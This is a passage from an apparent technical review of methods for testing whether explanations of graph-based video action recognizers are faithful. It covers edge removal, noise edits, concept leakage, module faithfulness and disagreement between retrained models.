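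Di Mauro and colleagues measured how much this choice matters. They used integrated gradients to build two rankings of the edges, one based on deletion and one on silencing, and tested both rankings under both operations. They had 11 usable combinations of dataset and network in which the weights depend on the graph. In nine of these, each ranking looked more faithful than the other under the operation used to build it. In a tenth, the same ranking looked more faithful under both operations, but by a different margin. For some combinations, which ranking looked more faithful also depended on whether they measured the label's probability or its raw score.

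For networks that add up messages without weighting them, deleting and silencing gave identical results apart from rounding, as Di Mauro and colleagues had proved. None of the graphs came from video, but the arithmetic still applies. ViGAT's weights add up to 1 in each row, so its results could depend on which operation is used. The Object Relation Network adds its pair terms without weights, so deleting a pair has the same effect as silencing it.

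### Proposed repairs

The simplest fix is a less drastic edit. Vasu and colleagues, who test ordinary video classifiers, blur the pixels they want to remove instead of blacking them out. They replace a removed frame with a copy of the nearest frame they kept, which stops the movement without adding a blank frame. They avoid shuffling frames because that creates movements that never happened. However, a blurred cup is still a cup-coloured patch next to a hand, so some of the evidence may survive.

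Another fix is to train the network on incomplete graphs, as GInX-Eval does by retraining it and F-Fidelity by fine-tuning it. But the test then applies to a different network. If the original relied on the cup, the retrained one may learn to use the sink instead, so a small drop in its accuracy is weak evidence about what the original relied on.

Robust fidelity does not change the network and removes only a small random part of the graph at a time. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses it with the default settings, which remove about a tenth of the explanation's edges to test necessity and keep about nine tenths of the other edges to test sufficiency. This is sensible for large graphs, but the pruned graphs in *G3Ego* have fewer than three edges on average, so removing a tenth usually means removing no edges.

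Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, trace part of the problem to the way masks work. Multiplying a message by a number below 1 removes information, but it also makes the message smaller, and the shrinkage builds up from layer to layer. They found that this happens even when the mask keeps exactly the right edges. Their alternative mixes each message m with a random vector ε of the same length:

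new message = √ρ · m + √(1 − ρ) · ε

With ρ = 1 the message is unchanged, and with ρ = 0 it is replaced entirely by noise. With ρ = 0.36, the result is 0.6 times the message plus 0.8 times the noise. The squares of these weights, 0.36 and 0.64, add up to 1, so the expected squared length stays the same.

With correct explanations on two molecule datasets, noise moved the network's internal description of the graph 70.9% less than masking did, and reduced the loss of support for the original prediction by 78.8%. Luo and colleagues take this as confirmation that noise is the better edit. But a useful test also has to separate good explanations from bad ones, and their own comparison with random explanations is less encouraging:

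| Dataset | Edit | Loss with the correct explanation | Loss with a random explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rings-Count | Masking | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Rings-Count | Noise | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Rings-Max | Masking | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Rings-Max | Noise | 0.14 | 0.13 |

(The loss measures how far support for the original prediction falls.)

With noise, the correct explanation did no better than the random one on Rings-Max, and the gap on Rings-Count was well within the reported spread. Masking separated the two explanations somewhat on Rings-Max. Noise seems to disturb the network less, but these results don't show that it tests faithfulness better.

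The complete NICE method, which learns how much of each message to restore, has better results. Across eight molecule datasets, its recall of the annotated edges averaged 8.67 points higher than the strongest earlier method's, and its AUC-ROC, which measures how well it ranks the edges, was 7.57 points higher. These scores measure agreement with known chemical patterns, so they are evidence of faithfulness only if the network uses those patterns. Nobody seems to have tried the method on graphs of detected objects. A random vector in place of the person's message would have the right length but might not resemble any real object's message.

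### Networks that produce their own explanations

Some graph networks are designed not to need a separate read-out. An extractor selects a small part of the graph, and a classifier predicts the label from that part. The selected part serves as the explanation, which seems faithful by construction because the classifier receives little or nothing else.

Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, tested networks designed to give explanations of this general kind, including some that compare the input with learned examples. Using two sets of molecules and two sets of artificial graphs, they compared each explanation with a random part of the same graph, equal in size to the explanation. In seven of the 14 usable combinations of network and dataset, removing the random part affected correctness at least as often as removing the explanation did.

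The worst case was a network that distinguished graphs with a five-node "house" from graphs with a five-node ring with 100% accuracy. Removing the part of the graph marked by its explanation changed whether its answer was correct in 1% of cases, compared with 50% for a random part. On one of the molecule datasets, the same design did better than random, at 33% compared with 22%. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that such explanations may be faithful to the learned examples but lose accuracy when translated into nodes and edges.

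Explanations of whole classes have a similar problem. In *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) masked the patterns that two self-explaining networks had learned for each class, and concluded that neither network's patterns explained the class faithfully.

Even an ideal network of this type can fail a removal test. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, prove that the smallest part of a graph that gives the right label can have zero faithfulness. Let p be the share of changes to the rest of the graph that alter the label, and q the share of changes to the explanation that alter it. Then

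sufficiency = e^(−p)

necessity = 1 − e^(−q)

and faithfulness is the harmonic mean of the two, which is zero if either of them is zero.

A toy classifier answers "yes" if a graph has at least one edge. In a graph with three nodes (person, cup and sink) and an edge between every pair, the smallest explanation is a single edge, say person–cup. This edge is enough for a "yes" whatever happens to the other two, so p = 0 and sufficiency is 1. If it is removed, the classifier still answers "yes" because of the other two, so q = 0 and necessity is 0. Faithfulness is therefore 0, although this edge alone would make the classifier answer "yes".

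This redundancy problem is likely to be common in video. A tap, a sponge and a wet plate may each be enough to predict "wash dishes", so removing any one of them changes nothing. A low F+ therefore doesn't prove that an object was unimportant, and it helps to remove objects in groups as well as one at a time.

The smallest explanation can also hide how the classifier works. Suppose a second classifier outputs "yes" only if every object has an edge. Like the first, it outputs "yes" for the full triangle and for person–cup alone, so its smallest explanation is the same. But if the sink is put back without its edges, only the second classifier switches to "no". The smallest explanation is safe when the label depends only on some pattern being present, because adding objects can't undo the pattern. "Put cup in sink" might work like this, but "clear the table" depends on nothing being left on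 the table.

*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse failure. The extractor has access to the whole graph, so it can infer the label and encode it in its choice of what to highlight. In a kitchen, it might select the wall for "put cup in sink" and the floor for "take cup out of sink". The classifier would only need to learn this code to be right every time, even though the explanation would never include the cup.

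This can happen in ordinary training, without anyone planting it. One network classified images of handwritten digits, converted to graphs, with 86.8% accuracy while highlighting background pixels as its explanation. The paper's proposed check, the Extension Sufficiency Test, keeps the explanation and adds back different parts of the original graph to see whether the label changes. It rejected 99.5% of this network's explanations. The standard test, which keeps only the explanation, rejected 68.9%, and its results varied widely between training runs. For another network that highlighted the digits, the new test rejected only 2.4% of explanations.

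The new test may reject a faithful explanation, because its partial graphs can differ from the graphs the network was trained on. It also can't detect when an explanation is padded with irrelevant parts. One network, trained on sentences from film reviews, returned entire graphs as its explanations, and the test rejected none of them. A read-out that listed every object in the kitchen would also pass, so the result has to include the explanation's size.

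### What applies to graphs of detected objects

The arguments about redundancy and deleting or silencing edges apply to any graph, including graphs of objects. The hidden-code problem requires a learned selection step, so it doesn't apply directly to ViGAT, which passes on all 50 objects. It could arise in the relation-chain system of Hua and colleagues, where the saliency of each chain depends on all the others in the clip. That system could learn to score a common chain high for one action and low for another, so a chain's high rank would partly signal the label.

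The failure rates measured in these studies don't carry over to ViGAT. Most of the studies' graphs are molecules or artificial patterns with sparse edges and simple features, while ViGAT's graphs are much denser and have richer features. Removing the edge from the person to the cup still leaves an indirect route through the sink. Nobody has measured how often object rankings fail under these conditions.

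### A test for object rankings

The following protocol applies the removal tests to objects. It tests the graph stage first, with the bypass branch switched off if possible.

1. **Choose the clips and the label.** Pick the clips before looking at any explanation, and include some that the network gets wrong. Follow the predicted label throughout.
2. **Remove.** Take the top-ranked object out of the detections in every frame. Removing a cup from one frame does little if it is still in the other 119. If the system doesn't track objects, match them by class label and appearance. Run the test once with the object deleted and once with its messages silenced.
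3. **Replace.** Put an idle object from another clip in the empty place, so that the graph keeps its usual number of nodes. If the score recovers, the drop in the previous step probably came from the gap in the graph.
4. **Swap.** Exchange the object for one that should have a known effect, and write down the expected label first. Replacing the cup with a bowl should give "put bowl in sink", and replacing it with a different cup should change nothing.
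5. **Run the controls.** Repeat the edits on random objects from the same clip, with about 20 draws. Match them to the top-ranked object in number, box size, detector confidence and the number of frames they appear in. Also test a ranking by box size alone, which a useful read-out ought to beat.
6. **Compare within clips.** Record the change in the raw score and whether the label changed, then subtract the average result for the controls.

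Matching for size matters because a large object can affect the score simply by taking up more of the picture. Vasu and colleagues point out that tests which add evidence back are similarly biased towards methods with larger masks.

Editing the detections doesn't remove the cup from the bypass branch, or from the vectors of neighbouring objects if the system computed them from the whole frame. To test the complete system, someone has to paint the cup out of the video and run everything again, including the detector. This introduces new errors. *BeyondMasks* (2026), which evaluates software for removing objects from video, lists several in its scoring guide, including leftover fragments, objects that reappear for a few frames, shadows and reflections that stay behind, and new objects that the software adds. A person should check the edited clips for these. Painting out a patch of background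 of the same size also helps show how much the editing alone changes the score.

Interactions need one more calculation, because removing the person and the cup separately doesn't show whether the network used them together. Let D_person, D_cup and D_both be the drops in the raw score when the person, the cup or both are removed:

joint effect = D_both − D_person − D_cup

If the network adds separate evidence from each object, the joint effect is zero, and a read-out that shows the pair "person–cup" overstates the role of the interaction. If removing either object lowers the score by 3, and removing both also lowers it by 3, the joint effect is 3 − (3 + 3) = −3, and the evidence required both objects. If removing either one has no effect but removing both lowers the score by 3, the joint effect is +3, and each object could substitute for the other. Random pairs of objects from the same clip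 serve as the control.

The network may respond to any scene that contains both a person and a cup, so a strong joint effect doesn't show that it uses the relation between them. One way to test this is to keep both objects but shift the person's positions by a second or two, so that the hand reaches the cup at the wrong moment. If the score stays the same, the network was probably not using the timing of the contact.

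## Checking for information that escapes inspection

Removing or swapping detected objects tests only the evidence on the inspector's list. Information missing from that list can also reach the action label, either through a branch of the network that bypasses the objects or through leakage, where the numbers attached to a node labelled "cup" carry more information than the label shows.

### How much the bypass branch decides

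Baradel and colleagues tested the Object Relation Network's object branch and whole-frame branch separately and together, using a version built on ResNet-18, a small image network.

| Dataset | Object branch only | Whole-frame branch only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens (accuracy, %) | 29.9 | 38.3 | 40.9 |
| VLOG (mean average precision, %) | 27.1 | 35.0 | 37.5 |
| Something-Something (accuracy, %) | 10.3 | 31.3 | 32.1 |

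The object branch is the weaker one on all three datasets, and the published diagrams of object pairs describe only that branch. On Something-Something, the full system was right on 32.1% of clips and the object branch on 10.3%. So on at least 21.8% of clips, the full system was right and the object branch by itself was wrong. Those clips make up about two thirds of the full system's correct answers, and a read-out of object pairs can't account for them. On EPIC-Kitchens, the same calculation gives just over a quarter.

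Much of the whole-frame branch's strength probably comes from information about movement. In a separate test on Something-Something, adding layers that compare neighbouring frames roughly doubled the accuracy of a network that had processed each frame separately. The object branch shares the network's early layers, so it also gets some information about movement.

Because the system averages the two sets of scores, an inspector can also see which branch determined the answer for a particular clip. Suppose the whole-frame branch gives "put" a score of 5 and "take" a score of 1, while the object branch gives them 2 and 4. The averages are 3.5 and 2.5, so the system outputs "put" although the object branch favoured "take". A ranking of object pairs for this clip would therefore list the evidence for "take", which is not the answer the system gave.

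By contrast, Gkalelis and colleagues found that ViGAT scored 4.58 points higher on MiniKinetics with objects alone than with whole frames alone. Adding the frames to the objects gained another 1.66 points. A read-out from ViGAT's object path therefore covers the stronger part of the system, at least on this dataset.

ViGAT's object path can include much of the scene, because its detector returns 50 boxes per frame and has labels such as "tree" and "skate park". Its frame path is also weaker than the one in the Object Relation Network, because it gets one vector per frame from an image network that Gkalelis and colleagues didn't train further on video. ViGAT joins the vectors from the two paths before computing any scores, so the paths have no separate scores to compare for each clip. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that ViGAT mostly uses the things people handle.

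### What a node carries besides its label

Even with the bypass branch cut, the nodes can carry information that their labels don't show. ViGAT's graph receives numbers computed from the picture inside each box, not the class label. A box around a held cup also contains fingers and part of the sink, so the node shown as "cup" may also encode the hand, the grip and the background. If a read-out ranks this node first, a person will probably conclude that the cup mattered, even though the network may have used the position of the fingers.

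Most research on leakage concerns concept bottleneck models, which predict labelled concepts, such as "black wings", and then use them to predict a class, such as a bird's species. A detector followed by a graph network has a similar structure, with detected objects in place of concepts.

The usual definitions of leakage rely on two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about y, measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. The mutual information I(a; y) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once a is known:

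I(a; y) = H(y) − H(y | a)

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) uses a small example with two concepts, c₁ and c₂. The label y is "yes" if at least one of them is present. Suppose each concept is present half the time, independently of the other. Then y is "yes" in three cases out of four, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. If c₁ is present, y is always "yes", and if c₁ is absent, y depends on c₂ and is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". Knowing c₁ therefore leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average, so c₁ carries 0.31 bits of information about y.

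Now suppose a trained model outputs a number for c₁. The number is 0.9 when c₁ is present, 0.1 when both concepts are absent, and 0.3 when only c₂ is present. Anyone who rounds these numbers will find that the model is always right about c₁. But the unrounded number also gives away y every time, so it carries all 0.81 bits. The extra 0.5 bits are leakage. (The three outputs are invented, but Parisini and colleagues' trained models showed the same kind of pattern.) Their score for concept i, with the model's output written as ĉ_i, is

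leakage_i = max(0, I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)) / H(y)

which comes to 0.62 here. A second score measures how much the predicted concepts reveal about one another beyond what the true concepts do.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage differently, as what the predicted concepts add once all the true concepts are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

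By this definition the example has no leakage, because c₁ and c₂ together determine y. In an object graph, if the cup's vector encodes that a hand is present and "hand" is also on the list of detections, the first definition can count this as leakage, but the second doesn't. The first is better for checking whether the node labelled "cup" is only about the cup, and the second for checking whether the network used anything missing from the list.

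As an example of the second definition, a set of clips might all contain a person, a cup and a sink, with half showing "put cup in sink" and half "take cup out of sink". The labels leave one bit of uncertainty about the action. If a classifier using the feature vectors is 90% confident in each answer and is right 90% of the time, 0.47 bits remain, so the leakage is 0.53 bits.

Makonnen and colleagues estimate this quantity by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, then subtracting one average error from the other. They tested the method on artificial data with 30 levels of planted leakage. In nearly all the set-ups, the estimates fell as the planted leakage fell, most reliably with XGBoost classifiers, which combine many decision trees. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true amount of information, so a small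 positive estimate isn't strong evidence of leakage.

### Accurate labels can hide leakage

The concept bottleneck studies discussed here used still images, tables of numbers and simulations as data, and none used a detector-and-graph video model. They show how leakage can arise and go unnoticed, but we can't use their percentages to estimate how much leakage there is in ViGAT or the Object Relation Network.

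Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models that score the same on the usual measures. The models in one pair, trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes, differed only in how much weight training gave to predicting the concepts correctly. Both predicted every concept and every class correctly. They then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, which shouldn't affect accuracy when the predictions are already right. Class accuracy stayed at 100% for one model but fell to about 33% for the other, because its final layers had learned to rely on extra information in the exact values of the predictions, which a 0 or 1 doesn't carry.

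In an object graph, the detector can label every cup correctly while the graph stage relies on other information in the cups' vectors. Checking the boxes and labels against the video wouldn't reveal this.

The same study identifies several causes of leakage. Training may put too little weight on the concepts, or the model may have more room to describe a concept than it needs. The list of concepts may also lack information that the task requires, which increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. A final layer too simple to combine the concepts properly increased it in 7 of 9. At least two of these conditions are common in video systems. ViGAT has 768 numbers where the inspector gets one word, and a list of object names leaves out movement, which most actions depend on. Such systems very likely leak, but nobody seems to have measured it.

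*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to the training objective. The objective rewards the model for making each concept predictable from the numbers assigned to it, but doesn't penalise it for storing other information there. Those numbers could encode the whole image and still meet the objective. The Object Relation Network's penalty meant to keep class labels recoverable also does nothing to discourage storing other information.

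One of their experiments shows this. The concepts were an object's colour and size, and the model had to name its shape. Guessing among the four shapes would be right about 25% of the time, and colour and size help little. But the concept bottleneck model was right 100% of the time. Its internal numbers also removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the viewing angle, which was neither a concept nor useful for the task.

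To remedy this, Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the numbers for each concept towards a fixed value, such as 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. A strong penalty removed the information about the viewing angle and lowered accuracy on the shapes to 30.1%, which is about what colour and size can support. A weak penalty cut the measured leakage about the floor and wall colours from 18.1% to 2.5%, but accuracy stayed at 100%. A low leakage score for a few chosen factors therefore does not guarantee that the concepts decide the label.

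The remedy was less effective on photographs. On a dataset of bird species, even the strong penalty only reduced leakage from 3.8% to 2.4%, and it lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, leakage fell from 18.5% to 17.6% and accuracy from 73.8% to 70.5%.

### The case for allowing leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing all leakage is the wrong goal, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model restricted to them will be inaccurate. It proposes allowing "benign" leakage. The extra information must make up for what the concepts lack, and it must stay separate enough that a person can correct a concept and get a sensible change in the answer.

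To encourage this, he adds a training penalty for mistakes the model makes when all its concepts are set to their true values. He tested it on the bird dataset with only 22 of the 112 annotated concepts. The leaky model had 500 unlabelled numbers in addition to the concepts, which amounts to a bypass branch, though Espinosa Zarlenga counts it as a form of leakage. The leaky model classified 73.3% of the birds correctly, against 47.6% for a model without leakage. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well.

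For each species, he also listed the five inputs with the largest final-layer weights in each model. The leaky and non-leaky models shared 4.31 of the five on average. Two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, so the leaky model was almost as similar to a non-leaky model as a retrained copy was. Without the extra penalty, the overlap was only 2.01.

This is good evidence that the leaky model uses the concepts in a familiar way, but much weaker evidence that the concepts determine the label. Even if five inputs have the largest weights, the other 500 can add up to more, and the gain of nearly 26 points in accuracy must have come largely from those 500.

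Espinosa Zarlenga replies to such concerns that a non-leaky model's concepts can't fully explain its predictions either if the list is incomplete. But this seems to confuse explaining why a bird belongs to a species with explaining why the model chose that species. Twenty-two concepts may be too few to identify a species, but they are still all that the non-leaky model's final layer used. His argument is strong for someone who wants an accurate model that accepts corrections, but weaker for someone trying to find out why the model gave an answer.

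Leakage is also easier to test in some forms than others. An inspector can switch off 500 separate numbers and measure the effect, but can't do this when the extra information is mixed into a cup's feature vector. Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't claim that leakage is always harmless and leaves open the concern that it helps models learn shortcuts.

### Modules that don't do what their names say

A related problem affects the steps of a calculation as well as its inputs. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) studies neural module networks, which answer a question by running a short program of small networks with readable names. To check "all the dogs are black", the program finds the dogs, filters them for black ones, counts both groups and compares the counts. An object detector proposes boxes, and each finding or filtering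 module gives every box a probability. This design resembles a detector followed by a graph network more closely than a concept bottleneck model does, but the experiments used still images and text, not video.

The researchers drew the boxes that each module should have selected in 536 examples. They counted a module's box as correct if its probability and its overlap with an annotated box were both above 0.5, and scored the modules by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1. They call the result module-wise faithfulness. It is narrower than faithfulness in general because it measures only whether each module does what its name describes.

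The first row of the table is the network trained in the ordinary way, only to get the final answer right.

| Version of the network | Accuracy (%) | Module F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Counting by adding up the probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Small counting module | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| Small module, other words hidden | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| Small module, pretraining on labelled boxes | 69.6 | 0.36 |
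| Small module with both remedies | 68.7 | 0.47 |
| Best possible with the detector's boxes | not applicable | 0.89 |

With ordinary training, the modules mostly didn't perform the functions they were named for, even though the researchers had supplied the correct program for every sentence. In one example, the finding module gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but the counting module still returned the right answer, three. The flexible counting module can do the finding and filtering itself because it has access to the visual features of every box. Training then does little to make the finding module learn its function.

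The first remedy is therefore a less capable counting module. It has fewer than 300 parameters and uses the probabilities and the overlap between boxes, but not the visual features. If the finding module selects the wrong boxes, the count is wrong and training corrects the selection.

The second remedy is to train the finding and filtering modules beforehand on images with labelled boxes. The third is to give each module only its own part of the sentence. Without this restriction, when the sentence was about llamas eating, the module for finding llamas selected none of them, presumably because it was selecting only llamas that were eating.

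Together the remedies raised F1 from 0.11 to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The new F1 is still only about half of what the detector's boxes would allow. Scores were much lower for rare objects than for common ones. The average score for finding dogs was 0.71, while the score for safety pins was 0.05.

Subramanian and colleagues also tested a bypass, a module in their network for questions about text that could answer directly and skip all the other steps. Removing it improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better for text) but reduced answer quality from 63.5 to 60.8. The bypass had harmed faithfulness because, whenever the network used it during training, the readable modules learned nothing from that question. A whole-frame branch might weaken an object branch in a similar way. Baradel and colleagues trained the object branch before the full network because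 this improved accuracy, and it may also reduce this problem.

The same caution applies to the names of edges and graph layers. A powerful network placed after the graph can compensate for edges that don't represent the relations they are named after, and the final accuracy won't show the mismatch.

### Four checks, in order

An inspector can use four checks to look for both ways that information can escape inspection. The order matters because each check removes a possible cause of a misleading result in the next.

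The first is to cut the bypass. In the Object Relation Network, using the object branch's scores alone is enough. In ViGAT, it is safer to replace the whole-frame vector with its average over the training videos than with zeros, which may be unlike anything the later layers have received. The inspector should record how often the action label changes, and shouldn't use an object read-out to explain the clips where it does. Cutting the bypass shows how much the existing system relies on it. It also helps to train a copy without the bypass, which shows how well actions can be recognised from the objects alone.

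The next check is to replace the features with labels and boxes and retrain the graph stage. Any accuracy lost depended on numbers that a person can't read. Baradel and colleagues' results include a partial version of this check, with the whole-frame branch left on. On EPIC-Kitchens, the system scored 38.3% with no objects, 37.8% with an object branch that received only class labels, and 40.9% when that branch received labels, mask shapes and appearance together. The readable labels alone were no help on that dataset. On VLOG, they raised the score from 35.0% to 35.9%, while appearance alone raised it to 35.5%. It makes sense that labels helped there, because the VLOG task is to say which kinds of object a hand touched.

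Some of the loss in this check is not harmful leakage. For example, an appearance vector may encode whether a cup is full, a fact about the cup that its label can't express. To measure the loss in bits, an inspector can use Makonnen and colleagues' method, which compares the average errors of two classifiers, one trained on labels and boxes and the other on labels, boxes and features.

The third check looks for what the features carry. Keep the cup's label and box, and swap its appearance vector for that of another cup, in every frame. If the network needs only to know that the object is a cup, the action label should stay the same. The choice of the other cup is important:

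- A vector from the same cup in a neighbouring frame shows how much the label changes from small differences in the picture.
- A vector from a different cup in a clip of the same action shows the effect of colour, size and lighting.
- A vector from a cup in a clip of a different action shows whether the cup's node carries information about the action.

Suppose the second kind of swap changes 10% of labels and the third changes 40%. The difference suggests that the cup vectors contain a lot of information about what was happening to the cup, especially if the new labels match the clips the vectors came from. An inspector could then compare held cups with cups standing on a table to find out whether the hand is responsible.

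The last check is to change an object's label and see whether the predicted action changes. This can't happen in ViGAT, which doesn't take the label as input. The Object Relation Network does use the label, but changing "cup" to "bowl" might have no effect simply because the appearance vector still indicates a cup, so the test is worth repeating with a bowl's appearance vector too.

Some label changes should not affect the prediction. Baradel and colleagues' network predicts only the verb on EPIC-Kitchens, so changing a cup to a bowl should not change a prediction of "put", but changing a knife to a sponge should make "cut" less likely. On VLOG, changing a cup to a bowl should lower the score for touching a cup and raise the score for touching a bowl.

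Failing this check is stronger evidence than passing it. Parisini and colleagues point out that if correcting concepts makes a concept bottleneck model worse, leakage has occurred, but that a model can respond well to corrections and still leak. In an extreme case, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary image network without teaching it to predict the concepts, but penalised the mistakes it made when 22 of its internal numbers were set to the true concept values. The network then responded to corrections as a concept bottleneck model would, although it could still use everything else in the image.

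## Checking whether retrained models give the same explanation

The checks so far all apply to one trained network. Training the same design again with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) produces a network with different weights. The second network may be just as accurate, yet its read-out may rank the sink first for a clip where the first network's read-out ranked the cup first.

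### Equally accurate for different reasons

The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It can arise because training data often contain several cues that predict an action equally well. When someone puts a cup in a sink, the cup gets closer to the sink, the arm moves down and the hand opens. If these nearly always happen together, relying on any one of them gives similar accuracy in training, so the random starting weights may determine which one the network uses.

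The Rashomon set is the set of models whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the best model's:

R(ε) = { f : L(f) ≤ L_best + ε }

Here L(f) is the loss of model f, such as its error rate on test data. Nobody can list every network that qualifies, so researchers train many copies and keep the ones that do.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets and two datasets of small images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy within a pool typically varied by less than half a percentage point around 86%, but at least two networks within the tolerance gave different labels for up to about half of the test images.

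For pairs of networks that gave the same label, they also counted how many of the most important input features the two shared. On the tabular data, changing the starting weights generally reduced this overlap more than changing the order of the training examples or the pattern of dropout (units switched off at random during training). On the images, the effects of the three sources of randomness differed much less.

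The instability may also come from the explanation method. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) tested this on networks trained with data from four online courses. The importance scores changed a lot when the network's seed was changed, but much less when the explainer's seed was changed, and hardly at all for two of the courses.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes "one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set", the set of models that perform about equally well. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know why the deployed network labelled a clip "put cup in sink", because the explanation is still faithful even if other networks disagree with it. But people tend to draw broader conclusions, such as that the cup is what identifies the action, or that next month's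 version will use it too. Someone who approved a network because it relied on the cup would have to check again after every retraining.

The differences can also show up in behaviour. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes decision-making policies that had different feature attributions but behaved identically until conditions changed. Similarly, a network that relies on the sink and one that relies on the cup might score the same on the test clips but give different answers in a kitchen where people wash up in a bowl.

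### The driving study

The closest evidence for object graphs comes from *Rashomon in the Streets*, the 2025 study of driving actions. Its researchers turned 2,131 nuScenes scenes into symbolic graphs like those described earlier, each covering five frames. They then trained two kinds of model to find the object that caused the car's action:

- 100 boosted-tree models (collections of small decision trees, each correcting the ones before it), which judge the car and one other object at a time. All 100 performed within 2% of one another.
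- 116 graph networks, which process the whole scene. Only 32 reached 95% of the best one's performance, so the researchers compared those.

For the object each model picked, they ranked the features using SHAP, another attribution method. The pair models had 42 features and the graph networks had 45. They measured agreement between the rankings in two ways.

The first measure, Fleiss' kappa, considers only whether a feature is among the top k:

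κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is how often two models agree about a feature, and P_e is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.6 to 0.9 for the most influential features, a level of agreement the paper calls "reassuring". As k increased, kappa fell for the graph networks and stayed steadier for the pair models.

High kappa values may not show that retrained models give the same explanation. The paper cites a version of kappa that assumes a uniform chance distribution, which sets the expected chance agreement, P_e, to one half when a feature can only be "relevant" or "not relevant". Two models that each pick one feature out of 45 at random will agree that at least 43 features are not relevant, so they get a high score by chance. If each model picks k of n features at random, the expected score is (1 − 2k/n)². For 45 features, that is 0.91 for the top one, 0.60 for the top five,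 0.31 for the top ten and 0.01 for the top 20. Under this version, chance alone could produce both the high values and the decline. But the paper also says that P_e reflects the overall shares of the two categories, and in that version random picks would score zero on average. Without knowing which version the researchers computed, it's hard to conclude much from the kappa values.

### Kendall's W

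The second measure, Kendall's W, compares the whole rankings. It is 1 if all the models produce the same order. Suppose three models rank the objects in the cup clip:

| Object | Model A | Model B | Model C | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Person | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Sink | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

If the models agreed, the sums would be far apart (3, 6 and 9). If their differences cancelled out, every sum would be 6. W measures the spread:

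W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of models, n is the number of things they rank, and S is the sum of the squared distances between the rank sums and their mean. In the example, S = 4 + 0 + 4 = 8, so W = 96/216, or 0.44.

That sounds like moderate agreement, but random rankings don't give a W of zero. A formula in SPSS Tutorials' *Kendall’s Concordance Coefficient W* converts W into the average Spearman correlation between pairs of rankings, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones:

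average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

The average correlation is zero when W = 1/m, so 1/m is the chance level. With three models the chance level is 0.33, and the 0.44 in the example corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.17. The chance level is about 0.03 with 32 models and 0.01 with 100.

| Models | Predictions | Mean W | Lowest and highest W for a scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair models | All | 0.32 | 0.08 to 0.61 |
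| Pair models | Correct only | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.61 |
| Graph networks | All | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Graph networks | Correct only | 0.14 | 0.03 to 1.00 |

Across all predictions, the average correlation was about 0.31 for the pair models and 0.04 for the graph networks. So the graph networks' rankings had almost nothing in common, though the networks performed about equally well.

The researchers note that agreement among the graph networks doubled for correct predictions, meaning those that picked the object human annotators had marked. However, counting only correct predictions leaves fewer networks to compare, which automatically raises W. If the average correlation stayed at 0.04 and only about ten of the 32 networks were right about a typical scene, W would be 0.14 without any real increase in agreement. If only one network was right, W would be 1, because a single ranking always agrees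 with itself. That could explain the maximum of 1.00, which the researchers interpret as perfect agreement between networks. They don't report how many networks were correct for each scene.

Kappa does not rise automatically in this way. For the graph networks, it was lower on correct predictions than on all predictions, which surprised the researchers and is another reason to doubt that the networks agreed more when they were right.

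The pair models' rise from 0.32 to 0.40 is more likely to be real. The same effect could produce it only if about eight of the 100 models were typically correct. The pair models' highest W also stayed at 0.61.

### What the disagreement could mean

The study compared features rather than objects, so it doesn't show that retrained networks would rank a scene's objects differently. On correct predictions, the networks all selected an object that the annotators had marked, and their explanations mostly differed in which of its features mattered. Some of those features probably overlap. A pedestrian who is "very close" may also be level with the car, so explanations that name different features could describe much the same fact.

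The task, explaining a car's action, also differs from naming what a person does in a video. The researchers tried only one graph architecture, adapted from the network of Belmecheri and colleagues, which had an F1 of just 27.3% at finding relevant objects. Explanations from better networks might agree more.

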